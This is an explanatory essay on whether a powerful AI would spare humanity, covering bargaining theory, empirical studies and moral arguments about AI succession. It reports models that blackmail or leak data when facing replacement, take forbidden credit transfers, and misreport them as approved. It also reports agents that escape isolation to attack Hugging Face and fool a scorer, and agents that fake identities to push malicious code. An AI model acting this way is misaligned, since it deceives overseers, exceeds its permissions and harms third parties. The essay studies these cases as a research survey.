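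Repeated dealings often keep people honest because anyone who cheats can expect to suffer for it later. Fearon explains why this may fail when one attack can eliminate the other side. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Even if they expect to keep meeting, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because he may not survive it.

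Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids this problem only if the AI expects to gain more from trading with people than from killing them and taking everything they own. In that case, it won't want to kill them. Otherwise, people can't deter it by threatening to stop trading, because killing them would end the trade anyway.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence about people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can make people less inclined to fight. But no group in these cases could make unlimited copies of itself and do all of the other group's work.

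### What if the AI becomes much stronger?

An AI might sincerely prefer peace while it is weak but have no reason to keep its promises once it is strong. People who foresee this might attack while they still can. Fearon shows that such a war can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and would both prefer a lasting deal.

Suppose humans and an AI divide $100 every year, and both value each year's money 10% less than the previous year's. The whole series is worth $1,000 today. A war costs each side $200, and the winner gets all the money from then on. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year but a 90% chance from next year on.

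If humans fight now, they expect

0.9 × $1,000 − $200 = $700

If the humans wait a year, their chance of winning falls to 10%, and they would expect to lose $100 by fighting. The AI could then demand everything, and they would do better to give in than to fight. The most the AI can offer them for keeping the peace is therefore this year's $100. They expect to gain more than that by fighting now, so they attack.

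Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans $75 a year forever to a war. Humans would value the deal at $750, and the AI would get $250 instead of expecting to lose $100. The deal fails because nothing would make the AI keep paying once it was stronger. Fearon cites German leaders in 1914, who feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but nobody could have made a stronger Russia keep that promise.

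Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem, which they call a Thucydides trap after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. They argue that rights to trade avoid it because trade makes both sides richer. But in the example, a slight gain from trade wouldn't prevent the war. The AI would need to have so much to lose by attacking that, even at its strongest, it would leave humans a future worth at least $600 today.

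Slowing the AI's growth could help more. Fearon points out that a rising power may choose to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy, because privacy could hide new abilities. But people would have to enforce these limits while they were still strong enough.

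People could also try to make a takeover less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy things an AI wanted if it took control. By Fearon's reasoning, this would make war worse for the AI and so widen the range of peaceful deals it would prefer to fighting. But a false alarm could endanger people, and a sufficiently capable AI might disable the system before taking control.

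None of this shows that an AI would keep its side of a bargain after becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein mainly consider AIs of roughly human ability, which might lose a war. They accept that a much more powerful AI might neither need anything from people nor risk anything by destroying them. In that case, its earlier contracts would restrain it only if it valued keeping its word or if someone else could enforce them.

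Trade among AIs might help protect humans. If many AIs owned property and traded with one another, each would have reason to support laws against theft. An older AI might worry that if the others could rob humans for being slow and unproductive, they would one day rob it too. Similarly, workers support laws that let retired people keep their savings, partly because they expect to retire themselves.

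AIs could agree to protect one another's property while dividing up what humans own. Humans would be easy to tell apart from AIs, so no AI would need to fear being next. European colonists had courts and contracts among themselves and still took Native American land. A law that protected humans would be most secure if some AIs also depended on it and were strong enough to defend it.

### Could someone else pay for human survival?

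Even if humans had nothing left to offer, an AI might expect a reward from someone else for sparing them. It might meet aliens who cared about species like ours. Or it might suspect it was in a simulation whose makers wanted to see how it treated the people who built it. Christiano thinks that human civilizations that kept control of their AIs might run such simulations and reward the AIs that behaved kindly.

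Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources by sparing people. It sees a one-in-a-million chance that someone would pay it 1% of its resources for doing so. The expected payment is

10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

or ten times the cost. Since sparing people could cost so little, an AI might do it for a very unlikely reward.

Christiano also thinks AIs might cooperate with distant civilizations they never meet. If minds far apart reason in similar ways, an AI's decision to help others is some evidence that others are deciding to help it. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, might then spare humans because some of those civilizations would want it to, and hope that they were making a few paperclips in return. Soares says this argument has seemed like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

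Soares's main reply to all these hopes is that someone must still want to give up resources to save humans specifically. A paperclip maximizer has no use for gratitude, so the buyer would have to spend resources on paperclips. Aliens or simulators might prefer to use those resources for their own projects, and Soares asks why they would buy human survival rather than giant gold obelisks. If the AI has no more reason to expect a reward for sparing people than for doing any of countless other things, the chance of that reward could be far below one in a million.

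Soares doesn't rule out that some aliens would be kind enough to pay an AI for humans. But instead of living people, they might accept records of human minds, which they could use to bring people back. He finds it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains, kill everyone, and keep the scans in case it ever met a buyer.

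## Do today's AI systems harm people when their goals conflict with ours?

No superintelligence exists to study, but researchers can use today's AI systems to test a more modest claim, that an AI with no wish to hurt anyone may still do harm when harm helps it achieve its goal. The theory of instrumental convergence would look much less relevant to real machines if capable AI systems never did this, but even if they sometimes do, it doesn't follow that a more powerful AI would kill everyone.

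The tests mostly use language models as agents, meaning the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a command line. The researchers usually supply the goal, so the results mainly show what methods an AI will use to reach a goal it was given. They are weaker evidence of what goals it would pursue if left to itself.

### When an AI's plans are under threat

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models jobs in fictional companies. The models' goals clashed with their operators' plans, or the models faced replacement. Some resorted to extortion or leaked information.

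Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *AM-Bench* that the three scenarios in that study were contrived and put the models under immediate time pressure. They wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries, including finance and healthcare. In each, an AI assistant has two or three simple office tasks. While doing them, it comes across a threat to one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access to data. It also comes across an opportunity to do something improper, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. Nobody points out either, which should make the model less likely to suspect a test.

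Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times on each of ten models, for a total of 875 runs per model. They also tried removing the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows how often seven of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
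| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Models hardly ever misbehaved when they had neither a threat nor an opportunity. When they had an opportunity, adding a threat made a large difference to the Gemini models but little to Grok 4.20, and GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved more often without the threat. Self-protection can't explain misconduct when nothing threatened the model, so the theory accounts for only part of these results.

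In the same scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in about 543 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about two, so a great deal must depend on how developers build and train a model. Misconduct didn't simply increase with ability. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less than GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so in 7% of runs.

Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the responses. A human expert who checked 105 of them mostly agreed with its judgments, but it sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious, so some of the rates may be too high. "Misconduct" here ranges from misleading a user to sabotage, so a 62% rate, though it would be alarming in an office assistant, doesn't measure willingness to kill.

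### Does rewarding success teach models to seek power?

If power helps with almost any goal, training an AI to succeed might also teach it to seek power. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They wrote 76 tasks to test whether models would evade shutdown, hack computer systems, copy themselves, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share their developers' aims, or deceive people.

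Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) gave these tasks to 16 versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during successive stages of its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for solving math, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check.

Alparslan and colleagues found that the earliest version of the model they tested showed instrumental behaviour on 25% of the tasks. The rate rose to 38% after training that taught the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and to 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end of training. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% in the earliest version to 22% in the final one, though they didn't test the versions in between.

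Rewarding the model for solving mathematics problems didn't steadily make it more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such problems give a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If so, the result may not carry over to AIs trained on long projects, where money and influence would help.

The fall is better established than the peak, because two AI judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers but on only 55% of the answers at the peak, little more than the 50% expected from random guessing. But the model might have stopped expressing such plans without becoming less inclined to make them.

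The tasks record what a model writes, and some of the prompts come close to requesting a plot. In one, the AI has to make a climate conference succeed and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt requests any steps that humans might not notice immediately, so a model that proposes a secret scheme may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues class 37 of the 76 tasks as having a socially beneficial aim like this one, so the test covers worthwhile goals as well as pointless ones.

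### Do models have preferences of their own?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) investigates what AI models prefer when nobody has given them a goal. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair the model would prefer.

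To see whether the answers fitted together, they looked for scores that would explain them. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x), and a variance σ²(x) that allows the model's liking for it to vary from one occasion to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the parrot's average score is 1 higher than the alternative's and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

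The scores worked better for larger models. The largest models contradicted themselves, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the cases Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Their preferences are therefore nearly coherent, which is the least demanding sense of "valid". When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

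Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to object more to future changes in their values, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim, however, that present models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, most larger models disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

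*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) surveyed 106 models and found that the advanced ones converged on a narrow core of values, which adds evidence that models have something like a consistent outlook. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier questionnaire studies in which models' answers shifted with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating questions and swapping the order of the options.

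A model with consistent preferences might still not act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. On every task, the models did no better work for an outcome they had ranked highly than for one they disliked or for no reward. So GPT-4o's high ranking of its own well-being is weak evidence that it would harm anyone to protect itself.

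### Do models misbehave in more realistic tests?

A model that blackmails a fictional executive might be treating the scenario as a story and playing a part in it. If it detects signs of a test, it might behave differently from how it would in real use. It might also misinterpret its instructions. In one set of experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown to finish simple mathematics tasks, but a later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

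Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce these problems by using realistic, low-stakes jobs. They set up seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service running on a tight budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. They tested ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, 1,680 runs in all.

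The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including some in which the rules allowed it. In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not work, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it much less often if it was useless than if it was useful. They therefore seem to have taken it partly because it was useful, as the theory predicts, although each model was only trying to finish a particular job.

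When the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove deliberate deception.

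Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each. But a model that took the shortcut 1.8% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of showing no cases in 168 independent runs.

Models clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and in ten of those they didn't take the shortcut. They may have suspected a test in other runs without mentioning it. Small changes to the task also made models less likely to take the shortcut. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in only four of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the rules worked equally well.

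### Two incidents in July 2026

AI agents have also acted against real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, so they looked for another way to pass. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that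 they could fool it, and less to find legitimate solutions.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own success. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain their willingness to help, but the investigators didn't look into that.

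The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making several errors and expect they missed others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

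Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

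Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it. In some runs, mistaken instructions led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that their targets were real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), two testing organisations disclosed such incidents on the same day in August.

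### Ordinary goals pursued too far

The agents in both incidents had an understandable goal, which was to complete a task or pass a test that people wanted them to attempt. This goal was not strictly opposed to their operators' goals. If every task had been solvable, an agent could have passed honestly and given OpenAI the result it wanted. The conflict arose because the agents tried to succeed by methods that their operators would have forbidden.

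Rules and other people's interests therefore weren't enough to stop some agents. It is much harder to tell whether they would have killed someone if that had helped. Killing people would not have improved their scores, so their not trying is no evidence that they would have refused. Their tasks also had an end, unlike making as many paperclips as possible.

Good conduct in office tests may not carry over to harder tasks. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, joined the attack on Hugging Face. The tasks were very different, though, and most of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents may also see behaviour too rare to show up in a few hundred runs.

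AISI warns that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that might be the last, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A takeover by many AIs would probably require them to coordinate without permission and break rules they understood, and hundreds of agents did both in July. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

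## Would valid goals give an AI a claim on the future against humans?

Even if an AI matters morally and its goals pass every test of worth, it would need a further argument to claim a right to displace people, because people's goals can pass the same tests. A cancer researcher has an excellent goal, but she may not take her neighbour's kidneys or knock down his house to pursue it. Most moral theories limit what anyone may do for a good end, though they disagree about whether enough good can override the limits.

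### Three moral theories and one valley

Imagine an AI trying to find out how life began on Earth. It wants to build an enormous laboratory in a valley where 10,000 people live, and it is powerful enough to take the valley without their consent.

A consequentialist judges an action by how good its results are. Suppose the research would be worth 100 points in the valley but only 60 in a desert, and the residents' lives are worth 50 points if they stay and 40 if the AI moves them.

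| What the AI does | Research | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the residents and builds in the valley | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Builds in the desert | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Moves the residents and builds in the valley | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Killing the residents is the worst of these options. But if there were nowhere to move them and the desert laboratory were worth only 40, killing them would score highest, by 100 points to 90. Many consequentialists would still tell the AI to follow a firm rule against killing, because an agent that kills whenever its calculations favor it will sometimes miscalculate. Carlsmith points out that anyone who follows such a rule in a hard case is trusting something she has not fully calculated.

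Kant held that every rational being has a dignity that nobody may trade for something else, and that we must treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. Most Kantians would say that killing the residents treats their lives as worth less than a better building site, even if the AI isn't using them for anything and only wants them gone. The AI may offer to buy the valley, but if the residents refuse, it has to go elsewhere, even if it then never makes its discovery. Kant's principle covers rational beings in general, so it might protect the AI too, in which case people could not wipe its memory just because they wanted its computers.

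The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist, held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To apply this test, he compared individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up. Each resident can object that she would lose her life. The AI can object that a ban on killing would make it give up a project it cares about. Her objection is much stronger, and would still be if a million other AIs were each slightly curious about the result. If the AI only wanted to move the residents, a contractualist might allow this in return for generous compensation, as governments sometimes move villages to build a reservoir.

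All three would give the AI's research some weight, so the residents could not wreck a laboratory in the desert just because they didn't understand its purpose. All three would also forbid the AI to kill the residents while it had a reasonable alternative. The three disagree seriously once the AI stands to gain an enormous amount.

### Utility monsters and digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more well-being from others' sacrifices than they lose by making them. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, so they would apparently have to give the monster everything, even if that meant sacrificing everyone else.

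No human being is much like a utility monster, since a tenth meal does anyone less good than the first. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some AIs could be. A conscious digital mind might need fewer resources than a person, think much faster, and perhaps feel pleasures beyond the human range. Suppose, using invented figures, that one such mind runs on a single watt and lives through 1,000 years of experience in each calendar year. The 100 watts that a human body uses could run 100 of these minds, which would together have 100,000 years of experience each calendar year. If each of those years were as good as a human year, a utilitarian would count 100,000 times as much well-being from the same power.

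Carlsmith calls utilitarianism "omnicidal", at least in theory and given enough power. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, or almost anything else someone might want to maximize. Bostrom imagines an extreme case of this problem, in which only pleasure has value and a perfectly moral superintelligence therefore kills everyone.

How little a utilitarian would leave for humans depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping. Suppose humans receive a share h of everything and gain √h in well-being, while a digital mind receives the remaining share a and gains 1,000 × √a. The total is highest when

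h / a = 1 / 1,000²

so humans get about a millionth. A millionth of the Sun's output is far more than people need to stay alive. But an AI that can copy itself need not give ever more to one contented mind. It can use each extra watt to start a new mind that has had nothing yet, and then the benefit never tails off. On those assumptions, humans get nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose only one part in 10,000 of what she could have had. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, humans would still have as much as they have today. A strict utilitarian would take the last 0.01% as well, but anyone unsure that utilitarianism was true would have a good reason to leave it to humans.

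Other moral theories resist the monster's claim at an earlier step. Some give extra weight to the worst off, who would be the humans. A contractualist can add that not creating a mind wrongs no one, because there is no one to complain. This argument no longer applies once a billion happy digital minds exist. Each would then have a life to lose, and switching them off to save electricity for humans would also need a justification.

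Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. This is plausible if "morally good" means that we ought to let extinction happen after weighing everything, including people's rights. It is much less plausible if it means only that the world would contain more well-being afterwards, since the residents of the valley could justifiably resist even if the AI's calculations were correct.

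### Should humanity replace itself?

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures with much better lives. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that they could fairly easily leave out human defects such as cruelty, ageing and self-defeating desires.

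Shiller's argument begins with duties to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for a modest profit now if people in the future would suffer badly for it. But a different climate policy would lead to different couples meeting and different children being born, so many of those who suffer would otherwise never have existed. The wrong therefore cannot be that we made those particular people worse off. Shiller does not commit to any one explanation, but he argues that a requirement not to lower future well-being would have to be a requirement not to choose a future with less well-being over one with more. If we accept that, he thinks, we should also accept that we ought to improve the future greatly when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

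Shiller argues that human lives use up land, energy and materials that could support artificial lives of much higher quality, so the good and decent thing would be to let artificial children take our place. He rules out forcing this on anyone and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company.

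Shiller grants that imperfection may make life deeper, but he argues that evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could build in whatever imperfections did the most good. He argues against improving human beings instead, because it is probably easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair one, and improved humans would still need farmland. As for keeping humans around for variety, he thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and he would allow a few small human communities to remain.

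The resource argument looks weaker beyond the Earth. If artificial creatures could live on asteroids or on the Sun's spare light, keeping humanity would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. Although nobody dies early under the proposal, it could still harm people considerably. Someone who hoped for grandchildren, or wanted her language to survive, would lose something that an artificial companion might not replace.

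Even if Shiller's argument succeeds, it does not give an AI permission to take over. It applies to people who choose their successors carefully and know that those successors will flourish. If an AI has escaped human control, people have not carefully chosen it as their successor and do not know that it will flourish. Shiller also acknowledges that a reader may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, perhaps that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious.

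### "Which side are you on?"

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that humans have to win this kind of argument before they may take their own side. In *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study us and conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until they remove us. A person might find no flaw in their reasoning, but Williams thought the question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" and that someone who offered to help the aliens would have missed the point.

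He thought there was no point of view of the universe from which humans could matter more than anyone else. Humans matter to humans, and that is enough to give a person a reason to pull a stranger out of a fire before helping the other animals in the building.

*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar case from family life. Its author would not sterilize or kill members of his family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and he objects that people who want AI to succeed humanity ignore this kind of preference. He could accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. Confucian philosophers have long defended graded love, in which we owe most to our families and less to strangers. On that view, we may owe even less to another species.

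The obvious objection is that racists take sides too. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer replied to Williams that people ask whose side you are on during wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence doubters. Williams thought racism was different because racists generally support their preference with false beliefs about the people they despise, whereas someone who rescues a human first need not believe anything false. This doesn't fully answer Singer, because a racist who dropped the false beliefs and kept the preference would still be doing wrong.

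Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, also reject species as a reason to care less about a being. They argue that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any morally relevant way, that we would owe those AIs similar consideration, and that having created them would probably add to our duties. *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months* likewise argues that anyone who wants to treat AIs as property must give a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that AIs are not human.

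Williams's argument is most persuasive as a defence of people under attack. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's child to free up a place at a good school. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify humans in resisting their removal without justifying cruelty to AIs. An AI might also feel loyal to its own kind. If so, both sides would have reason to defend themselves, but neither would have to accept the other's reason.

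### Would a future run by AIs be worth anything?

Some people in the field are less attached to a human future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked his audience to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. He asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He pointed out that we succeeded earlier species, and called it rather arrogant to think that our form should last for ever.

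*Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes these remarks and a *New York Times* account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". The economist Robin Hanson makes the case more gently in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), urging us to free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become.

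Sutton is right that humans have no guarantee of lasting forever. But the fact that we replaced other species shows only that replacement happens, not that the next one would be an improvement. Page's prediction has a similar gap, because the winner of a contest for resources is whoever is best at getting them, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, that winner might want nothing but paperclips.

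Paul Christiano has asked when an AI that doesn't share its makers' aims would still be morally valuable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* lists among his main points a distinction between an AI that can suffer, and so deserves our concern, and an AI whose preferences make it a desirable successor. People easily confuse the two, but an AI's capacity to suffer is no reason to put it in charge. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences when we are deciding whether to give it the future, because everything that comes later will depend on what it wants.

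Christiano disputes the comparison of AIs to our children, which leads many people to feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they decide to do. He says we could just as well compare AIs to companies, though he considers neither comparison accurate. His example is an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space, doing whatever an AI does in place of maximizing profit. He allows that this might have some moral value, but says it isn't obvious.

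He does think some unaligned AIs could be good successors, and describes an admittedly implausible way to get one. We simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilization, restarting if that fails. Shortly before the simulated people reach our level of development, we show them the real world and hand it over. Nobody has shaped them to share our goals, but their history resembles ours. Someone might well prefer leaving the universe to them over accepting, say, a 10% risk that it ends up with no one worth caring about.

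Christiano finds the golden rule a compelling reason to hand over control, since we would want a more powerful civilization to do the same for us. We could also test the simulated people first, and give control only to those who would give it to others in our position. One critic answered that it would be very hard to predict what an alien society would do with real power. Another thought that if we are glad to hand the future to such people, they must share our values in the way that matters, whether or not anyone trained them to. Christiano still prefers an AI that tries to do what people want.

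People who argue about this can disagree less than they seem to. In one long online exchange, a participant who seemed fairly relaxed about AI successors guessed that an unaligned AI built tomorrow would produce about 15% of the value of an aligned one. His more worried opponent had guessed 10–30%. They eventually noticed that they hardly disagreed, though neither had a way to measure the value.

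### Why tolerance may not extend to everything

Yudkowsky and Soares say they too would welcome a future full of strange minds and would hate to see people enslave machines that could think and feel. They object to handing control to whichever superintelligence someone happens to build first, because most possible minds do not value variety or the happiness of others, and an all-powerful mind of that kind would use up everything other civilizations might need. They call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance", because people who want many ways of life to flourish cannot give absolute power to something that would allow only one.

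A story by Soares illustrates why a complicated goal is no safeguard. An AI engineer is relieved to think that the AI's values won't be simple. The AI then burns every human for fuel, along with the children of aliens around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody watches them and the AI feels nothing.

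*Losing the Future*, another of the book's supplements, gives a more general reason for pessimism. It argues that a feature of present life will last into the distant future mainly if some mind values it for its own sake. Human brains are not the fastest possible computers, so an AI that valued consciousness only as a way of getting work done would probably find a better one. The future could even be worse than empty, because if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control worker machines, an AI indifferent to suffering might build billions of machines that felt it.

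The argument depends on what AIs are likely to want, and there is less agreement about that. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect a future run by AIs to be worthless often have the paperclip maximizer in mind, and assume that without extraordinary efforts an AI's preferences will be alien or random. AIs that learn from human writing may end up with preferences that are neither alien nor random. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that such a future would not automatically be valuable, but whether it would usually be worthless depends on facts about training that nobody yet knows.

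### Being nicer than a paperclip maximizer

Carlsmith thinks people often merge the fear that an AI with different values will kill everyone and take their property with the fear that it will end up with most of the universe and use it for things we find pointless. He separates the two by imagining a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. In a liberal society, this is nobody else's business.

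Suppose the sect is also unusually clever and hard-working. Trade with its members makes everyone richer, and they gradually come to own more than all other groups combined. They never harm anyone, and the rest of us always have ample room to live, but they turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder, because distant galaxies are not ours and the dispute is more like two countries racing to settle empty territory than like an invasion.

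Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, even for someone who finds their way of life dull. A person who woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip-makers, with the power to take it over, should mostly leave it alone, though she wouldn't have to adopt its goals. Carlsmith doesn't think we should try to satisfy everyone's preferences equally, because that would include the preferences of sadists.

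Tolerance in this sense has limits. A man may fill his own garden with paperclips, but he may not torture his children there or, Carlsmith says, torture digital minds on his home computer. Carlsmith acknowledges that drawing these lines takes a moral view of its own, and that a world in which everyone respected everyone else's boundaries could still be bleak, because love and beauty will last only if somebody who cares about them has enough power to sustain them.

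### Does the fear of slightly wrong values condemn other people too?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the mind in charge lacks just one important value. An AI that understood happiness but not boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. The reasoning is that two sets of values can lead to the same ordinary choices but very different futures when someone very powerful pursues them to the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that religious people and utilitarians both approve of giving to charity. With unlimited power, though, the utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

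Carlsmith asks why this reasoning should apply only to AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which would make them much like paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standard. Two egoists agree even less, since each wants everything for themselves. Someone who took the argument to its extreme would trust nobody else with the future. She might not even trust the person she will be next week, because reading a novel or falling in love could shift her values slightly.

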